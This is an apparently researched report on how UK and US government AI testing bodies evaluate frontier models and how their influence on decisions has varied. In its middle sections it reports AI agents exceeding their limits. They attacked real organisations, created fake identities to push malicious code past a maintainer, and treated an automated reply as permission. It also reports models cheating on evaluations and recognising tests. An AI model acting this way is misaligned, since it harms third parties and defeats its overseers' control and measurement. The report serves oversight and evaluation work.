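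UK AISI had disabled those safeguards for the test. Zero Energy also had no human security team, lacked one of Windows' built-in protections, and was much smaller and simpler than most organisations' networks. A set-up error put the models further inside the network than the testers had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that many real company networks may be less secure than Zero Energy.

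The developers had already announced the basic finding in both cases. Anthropic had called Mythos too powerful for general release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, rated the model Critical for cybersecurity on the company's own scale, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. UK AISI checked such claims independently and ran rival companies' models on the same network, a comparison neither company could easily have made.

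UK AISI's failed prediction suggests its experts also struggle to judge what will soon be possible. But Schmidt contrasted outsiders with people in the industry, so the failure would support him only if people at the labs had predicted better.

### Trends across many models

Before December 2025, UK AISI shared its test results mainly with government and AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of all those results together. The report uses tests of more than 30 models to examine how abilities and safeguards changed over two years, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

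Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that models succeeded at about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from less than 10% two years earlier, and that many could finish hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from 5% in 2023. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours across several generations of models from the same developer.

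No single developer could have produced the safeguards comparison, because it required attacking rivals' models with the same skill and effort. However, the time testers take to break a model's safeguards is an imperfect measure of their strength. It falls as testers gain practice, and a new automated method could suddenly cut it to minutes even if the model hasn't changed. UK AISI announced an automated method of attacking the best-defended systems only two months later.

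The growth rates went out of date almost as quickly. In February 2026, the institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, replacing its November 2025 estimate of eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The new estimate implied nearly a sixfold rise in a year, compared with slightly less than threefold under the old one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, so a planner who had relied on the November figure would have been badly unprepared by May. UK AISI said it was unclear whether these results were a one-off jump or a new trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

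The institute also measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 it found that the leading open models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber abilities, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The lag gives defenders some idea of how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes available without a company's safeguards. But the institute cautioned that the result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

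### The US centre's evaluations of Chinese models

In September 2025 the US centre published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models on 19 sets of tasks. It covered performance, cost, security and political censorship. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

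DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the centre needed no agreement with the company, and other researchers could test the same models. But the evaluation had a political purpose. The Trump administration had told the centre in its AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, and part of the centre's job is to help American companies compete with them. The 94% figure could still be accurate, but the centre might not have publicised an equally bad result for an American model.

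The centre returned to Chinese models in July 2026, when it and UK AISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The two bodies had been testing models together since 2024, when they examined OpenAI's o1 before its release. They found that Kimi K3 was less capable at cyberattack than the leading closed American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the model as already released, with its weights due to follow by 27 July. Neither government could have stopped Moonshot from releasing the weights, but testing the model beforehand could have given network owners a few days' warning.

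### Agents that attacked outside their instructions

UK AISI made one of its most important findings by accident, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026. The team had been comparing two practice networks, using seven models in 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 cases in ten of those runs where an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but a human reviewer refused.

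Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures can't give a reliable rate for either model because the runs weren't independent. Some agents left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

The testers had also made mistakes. In some runs the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody was watching the runs live, and UK AISI admitted it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and investigators had found no resulting harm when it published the report.

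Private testers had similar trouble. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a security company it uses, meant to keep its tests off the internet but misconfigured them. By the time Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered both cases on 4 August, the public already knew of attacks that had started in developers' own evaluations. UK AISI therefore wasn't the first to see agents attack real organisations, but it gave an unusually detailed account of one deceiving people to achieve its goal.

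The institute then tested before GPT-6 Astra's release whether the model would behave similarly, this time in a simulation with no connection to live systems. It published the results on 28 September. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. When the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only listed parts of the local environment were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked other targets.

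GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of the 29.2% may therefore reflect how the model handles a vague answer. A supervisor who said no might have prevented some of the attacks, but companies run agents so that people don't have to answer such questions.

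OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions. UK AISI's result doesn't contradict this, since a model can break fewer rules on average and still be much worse in one dangerous kind of situation. Someone who read only OpenAI's overall comparison would have missed that risk. This may be the best example of a government team learning something about a model's behaviour that the developer's general description left out.

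OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks, but UK AISI had switched off the relevant ones. The result therefore matters most for people who use the model without those safeguards, including OpenAI staff and outside testers.

### Inspect and other public tools

UK AISI has also changed how other people test models by releasing Inspect, a free software library for running evaluations, in 2024. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, chooses which tools the model may use and how long it may work, and says how to score the answers. Inspect then sends the tasks to the model, runs the model's commands in an isolated environment, and records every step. The tester can switch to another company's model without rewriting the evaluation, which makes comparisons easier and mistakes less likely.

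The institute has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for isolating agents, and Inspect Scout, which helps people analyse the records of long runs. Another tool, optstop, stops a test once its results are precise enough, so a small team can use its tokens on the uncertain cases. In October 2026, the AISI blog announced Transect, which is meant to help evaluators follow an agent's work and check their reading of it against the record.

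Private evaluators have adopted Inspect. METR, the American non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, replaced its own software with it, and the research institute Epoch AI uses it to run benchmarks. Both organisations have strong engineers and could have used something else, so their choice counts against Hadfield and Clark's claim that the public sector isn't good at inventing regulatory technology. It is also a sign of competence that doesn't depend on a developer's praise.

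A government's results can be hard to check even when outsiders have the same software. Outsiders can rerun the published evaluations on any model they have access to, but to repeat the Zero Energy test they would need UK AISI's network and a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off. The institute has good reasons to keep its hardest tests private, but a trusted outside team could repeat a sample of them under confidentiality, much as the institute planned for METR to review the July incident.

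### Why passing a test doesn't show that a model is safe

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but it might have with more tokens, better tools or a person guiding it. Testers can usually conclude only that a serious attempt to bring out the ability failed.

Even that conclusion depends on the number of runs. The percentages in the September test would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and three by GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs without an attack, its true rate could still be as high as about 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), almost exactly the rate measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without an attack to bring the limit below 0.1%, and even 0.1% would be alarming for a company whose agents do a million tasks a day.

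Repeating a test doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In April 2026 UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of its isolated environments. Despite some precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of its research. In the September evaluation, the institute named the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. A model that thinks its targets are fictional may attack more freely than it would in reality, while one that suspects it is being graded may behave better. In the July incident the targets were real, but UK AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood this.

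Models also cheat to score well, and UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If nobody notices, cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while deliberately poor performance makes it look less capable. Testers have to read the test records to tell which has happened, which is why so many of the institute's newer tools are for analysing those records.

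The results are also limited because UK AISI had tried Zero Energy only on OpenAI's models by 1 December, though it expected to test other labs' models. So they can't show how Anthropic's or Google's latest model compares with OpenAI's at attacking a defended network.

Testers also have no standard method for judging agents that act in the real world over days while people and other agents respond to them. A test on a practice network measures one attack with a clear end point. It doesn't show how often an agent will exceed its instructions during a month of ordinary office work, or what counts as a representative month. In July 2026, after more than a year of joint exercises, the international network of government testing bodies still listed open questions in AI measurement.

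Developers face the same problem. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". UK AISI said in its December 2025 report that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That may have been accurate for those models and tests, but in July an agent in its own laboratory invented people to vouch for malicious code. The testers could look for the same behaviour in GPT-6 Astra in the September simulation because they had already seen it once. They called finding failures that no earlier model had shown "an urgent and open technical question".

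## Independence, turnover and influence on decisions

A testing team can accurately describe a real danger without changing any decision. By the summer of 2026 the US centre had strong engineers, agreements with the leading developers and a way to test models in classified settings. But between April and July it had three heads and was ordered to stop publishing assessments. It played only a small part when the government blocked two of Anthropic's models. Like the US centre, UK AISI can't compel anyone to act, but its warnings reach the Prime Minister.

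### How a finding gets lost

If the US centre found a dangerous capability in a model, most of the people discussing the result would be unable to judge it for themselves. Suppose a tester there finds that an unreleased model can take over a company network. She writes up the result for the centre's director, who takes it to the head of NIST or to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary's department controls exports, which is one of the few legal powers the federal government can use against a model. White House staff and the NSA will want a say, and the developer may ask for time to fix the problem.

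If the centre is short of staff, it may never produce the finding. A team that has lost half its engineers might skip the test, and nobody outside would notice because there would be no report to leak.

Losing the director does a different kind of damage from losing a tester, because a director whom the Commerce Secretary trusts can call the Secretary at short notice, which a tester three levels down can't do. That trust takes months to build, and an acting director who is also running all of NIST has little time to build it.

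Officials can also withhold the report. This doesn't always reduce a team's influence, because the President might still hear the result in a classified briefing. But it stops other researchers from catching mistakes and Congress from seeing whether a decision followed the evidence.

Even an official who has read the report can ignore it. Transformer points out that the law doesn't oblige anyone in the federal government or at the AI companies to listen to the centre.

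Independence here means that testers can report their findings without interference from people with a stake in the result. Influence means that those findings affect decisions. A rough test of influence is whether the opposite finding would have changed the decision. Testers can have either without the other. A university laboratory, for example, may be independent but easy to ignore.

### The US centre, 2025 to 2026

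The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, was vulnerable to the Trump administration's workforce cuts because it was so new. Federal employees are usually on probation for their first one or two years, when an agency can dismiss them much more easily. In February 2025 news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary staff. The institute had started recruiting only about a year earlier, so most of its staff were probably at risk. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that month.

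NIST seems to have dismissed far fewer people than those reports predicted, and the institute survived. It is unclear how many of its testers left because of the cuts. The threat alone may have led some staff to leave, since engineers with offers from labs could go before being dismissed. Paul Christiano stayed and was still head of AI safety in July 2026.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became director of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

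Keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic would have dealt with most of his conflict of interest. Removing him instead suggested that the director's job depended partly on which companies the White House was quarrelling with. Future directors would have reason to remember this when reporting on Anthropic, whether their findings were good or bad.

His replacement, Chris Fall, was a more conventional choice. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* describes him as a neuroscientist who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research. Fall knew how federal science works, which Burns would have had to learn, but Burns knew how people build and test frontier models. The centre already had Christiano on its staff, so it could probably manage under either of them, provided the director stayed.

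Fall stayed for about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, and Stanciuc (2026) reported it the next day in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre.

Earlier that month the White House had launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the Commerce Department was participating but CAISI was not. The centre's testers were obvious people to include, since they had found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent the year before.

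On August 13, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China's Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. Earlier in the letter, he wrote that Fall had resigned, so his question isn't good evidence that the White House forced Fall out.

On 8 November the centre still had no permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which also mentioned other departures. Testing continued despite the turnover, and two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer in the summer that it was evaluating models and doing research as it always had. The turnover probably did more harm to its meetings with senior officials and to its recruitment, since the centre can't tell candidates with confidence who will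 be in charge in six months.

### What the centre stopped publishing

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a 9 June Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among those officials. The pause was to last while the administration carried out its June executive order, which gave the NSA a leading role in reviewing models. Some of the officials' colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

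The halt was narrower than most descriptions of it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, came out on 8 July. The testers judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. They put its overall ability about level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability about level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The centre's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI followed later in July. A NIST notice shows that the centre, under the name it took in the autumn, also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

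The centre kept publishing, but mostly about Chinese models and general practice. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to study how closely Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". But Khanna cited press reports that the latest evaluations of Chinese models left this out.

The good reasons for keeping test methods secret don't apply to the results. UK AISI publishes success rates for the same companies' models without explaining how to reproduce the attacks. Americans learned from a British government body how often GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets outside its instructions.

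Publishing only about foreign models also makes those reports less convincing, because readers can't tell whether an American model did as badly in unpublished tests. The centre's testers may have been scrupulous, but selective publication makes that harder for them to prove.

The first well-documented objection came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, in a letter of 30 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. His office reproduced the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd supported the NSA's role, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had let businesses avoid an unsafe product. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", which would leave room to hold back sensitive details.

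The administration finished the framework required by the executive order around the start of August, so the original reason for a pause should have been expiring. But in November, Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The new review process won't make up for the missing publications because, according to CBS News, neither the companies nor the government has to release the results or say who took part.

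### Who decided to block Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful Mythos 5, in the second week of June 2026. Within days the Commerce Department told the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The justification was national security, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic".

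The available law probably shaped the order more than any test did. American criminals can exploit a model's weak safeguards as easily as foreign criminals can, but export controls regulate what foreigners can obtain. They let Commerce act quickly against a product it had no general power to recall. A company can't easily check every user's nationality, which may be why a rule about foreigners led to a nineteen-day shutdown. Taken literally, the rule would also have covered UK AISI's testers, unless they had an exemption.

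Commerce formally made the decision, but Transformer describes the real process as a struggle among people with access to the President. It names the former AI czar David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, apparently with less influence, Lutnick. It also cites a Politico list of seven officials who joined the first White House discussions of Mythos, none of whom worked at CAISI. The list included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls.

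The centre was involved. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after those first discussions. Financial Express, citing Politico, reported that Fall was behind the talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access.

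Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, and the order of events favours that reading. Fall's known meetings with Anthropic came after the senior officials had begun their discussions, and the pressure to reopen access came from Bessent and Wiles. The officials may have decided mainly on other grounds and brought Fall in afterwards to work out the technical terms. It is also possible that the centre's test uncovered something alarming and set off the ban, which would mean the centre had great influence for a few days.

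A dated copy of the test report would do a lot to settle the question. The ban would look like a response to evidence if the report described a danger that the officials then cited, but more like part of the administration's dispute with Anthropic if it found nothing the company hadn't already disclosed. Outsiders can't tell because of the halt to publication, which began at about the same time.

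The reversal is just as hard to judge. NDTV reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks and said Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. A testing centre could have shown this by repeating the original test on the corrected model. If one did, the public saw neither the original result nor the new one. Without both, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fixed the problem or lobbied successfully.

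CAISI also played only a marginal part in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Transformer. Two such episodes in one summer worried even supporters of more oversight. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes a letter of 3 August from five senators, who called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They thought foreign customers might turn to Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable overnight, and they wanted Congress to establish a public process in law.

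The officials may have been right to block the models. They had classified information that outsiders lack, and a minister sometimes has to act before the testers have finished. Testers can establish what a model does and whether a fix worked, but they can't decide how much economic damage a reduction in risk is worth. The administration had people who could do this testing, and it seems to have consulted them late.

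### Working closer to the President

In the autumn, officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. They spoke to the Associated Press anonymously for fear of repercussions for current staff. Their account is consistent with the October report that three of the centre's senior staff were to move to that office.

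The events of June support the case for this arrangement. Senior officials close to the President decided what happened to Mythos and Fable, while the people who had tested the model worked for a small unit two levels down in another department. A tester who regularly attended those meetings could at least have said which claims about the model were wrong. Supporters cited no promise of money but thought being closer to the President might bring some. Kratsios, who runs a White House office, had already told Congress that the centre could use more resources.

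Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The experience with Anthropic suggests that an administration could also exaggerate a finding against a company it dislikes. A testing centre needs protection from both kinds of pressure, and being close to the President exposes it to them.

The White House had also removed one director, and senior officials there had taken part in stopping the reports, so there is little reason to expect them to protect the testers' freedom to publish. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center sees the appointment of Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force as part of a wider change. He thinks the administration is presenting model safety as a security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy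 and civil rights.

Other offices show signs of this secrecy too. The National Cyber Director's office declined to hand over key documents about the testing framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in late November that the Pentagon's renamed Super Intelligence Office had removed all but its top two officials from its public leadership page.

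A team can influence decisions without giving up this much independence. Britain's Taskforce reported jointly to the Prime Minister and a Secretary of State, and it published regular accounts of its work. The American arrangement's weakness is its informality. Nobody has said publicly which office receives the findings, whether the testers have a right to brief the President's staff, or who may change a draft. An aide could tone down a report in a phone call and leave no record. A written rule requiring the testers' own conclusions to go to the White House and Congress at the same time would keep most of the benefit of closeness and make quiet editing much riskier.

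### Why British ministers hear from UK AISI

UK AISI has a more direct route to the top of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In September 2025 the institute got an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, according to Transformer. The intelligence agencies already knew him, and he still had a large technical team under him, so his appointment probably weakened the institute less than interim appointments usually do, and less than one seems to have done in Washington. By the end of November 2026 two directors were signing the institute's letter to the Prime Minister.

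The institute also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, as it did on Zero Energy. Companies and ministers have long listened to the centre on computer security, so its backing gives the institute's results more weight. In July, the National Cyber Security Centre (2026) wrote about frontier AI models to the chair of the Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry and the financial regulators. Concern about these models had therefore spread beyond the technology department.

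The clearest evidence that UK AISI changes decisions comes from companies. OpenAI retrained classifiers and changed its product after the institute broke through OpenAI's safeguards. If the attacks had failed, OpenAI would have had no reason to make those particular changes.

Evidence from inside government is weaker. Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, repeated the institute's warning about losing control of AI to a parliamentary committee, which shows that he had read it or that someone had briefed him on it. But repeating a warning is easy, and it's harder to point to a law, a budget or a restriction on a model that would have been different if the institute's results had been different. British ministers had no legal power to hold back a release because of a bad test result, so there were fewer decisions that the results could affect.

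Transformer says the institute feeds its work into regulatory regimes and appears to have more influence across government than CAISI. This seems right, but the evidence supports only a tentative claim, because this kind of influence happens in meetings and shared drafts, and officials seldom announce that a test changed their minds.

Because Leung both works at the institute and advises the Prime Minister, he can hear a technical result from someone who helped produce it, without other officials simplifying it first. But if she advises him to adopt a policy and the institute's next test undermines the case for it, her staff may feel awkward about publishing the result. The link also depends on one person, and another Prime Minister might choose an adviser with no connection to the institute.

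So far the institute has kept publishing things that embarrass it or its hosts. In July it released results on two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, while the American centre was still under its restrictions. It described in detail how its own agents had attacked real targets, and it admitted that its prediction about Zero Energy had been wrong. A body mainly trying to please ministers or companies would have been tempted to keep quiet, at least about the attacks. The institute has also survived a change of governing party, which the American centre did only after changing its name and purpose and going through several changes of leadership.

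### Proposals to put the centre into law

Congress has never given the centre a permanent legal basis, so the administration can rename it, redirect it or take away its work without Congress's approval. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bipartisan bill to establish the centre in law, H.R. 9363, which Transformer calls the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026 as part of a package of AI bills.

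| Proposal | Funding per year | Main change | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Gives the centre a basis in law; orders a study of moving it out of NIST | Committee approval, June 2026 |
| Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | Same bill with more money | Withdrawn in committee |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | $100 million | Moves the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department; has it license private auditors | Not introduced by July 2026 |

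The centre had received $10 million a year for three years in a row, so the bill would double its funding. Obernolte told a hearing in July that the right amount would be closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop. He had offered an amendment to that effect but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that kept such bills under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, then $20 million. Both could be true, since a member may offer an amendment that can't pass to put the number on the record.

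Either figure would be an authorisation, which permits spending but doesn't provide the money. The appropriations committees decide each year how much the centre gets. A law that authorised $100 million could still leave the centre with $10 million, although the centre's supporters could cite the higher figure when arguing for more.

Establishing the centre in law would help with some of the failures of 2026. A president couldn't abolish it by memorandum, and job candidates could expect it to still exist in three years. But a law that only lists the centre's duties wouldn't have kept Burns in his post or kept the reports public. Congress would have to specify who can remove the director and for what reasons, and require the centre to publish its findings with only sensitive details removed, to prevent those failures. A fixed term for the director might be challenged in court, since presidents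 claim broad authority to dismiss executive officials. A duty to send every assessment to the relevant committees would probably be easier to defend.

NIST has a reputation for neutral measurement, and companies are used to working with it. Critics in Congress worry more about its parent, the Commerce Department, because it exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome a finding that would delay a profitable product. The draft Great American AI Act would move the centre out of NIST but leave it in Commerce, so it would do little about that conflict.

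Some lawmakers have discussed housing the centre in the Energy, State or Defense Department instead. The Energy Department has secure laboratories and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. It would suit tests related to nuclear or biological weapons, but the centre might publish even less there. Moving it within the executive branch would not have changed the events of April and June, because the orders came from officials who outranked any department.

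American transport has a better model for getting officials to respond to expert advice. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't regulate airlines or aircraft makers. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1975, and the Transportation Secretary now has 90 days to respond in writing to each of its recommendations. The Secretary can refuse, but has to give reasons. A similar duty for AI would leave the decision with elected politicians and their appointees. It would also have required someone to explain in writing in June what the centre had found about Fable 5 and why the ban did or didn't follow from those findings.

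Support for a stronger centre is unusually broad. OpenAI asked for one the week before the publication halt became known. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), in City Journal, which is published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued that the centre had the right focus but too little capacity. Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

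That support had not produced a law by early December 2026. H.R. 9363 seems to have gone no further than the committee vote in June, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Its sponsors would then have to start again, though November's elections may help them. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) refers to newly elected Democratic majorities and predicts that they will investigate the technology companies. If Khanna's questions about Burns, Fall and the missing reports are still open in January, the new majority's committee chairs could subpoena the documents instead of sending another letter.
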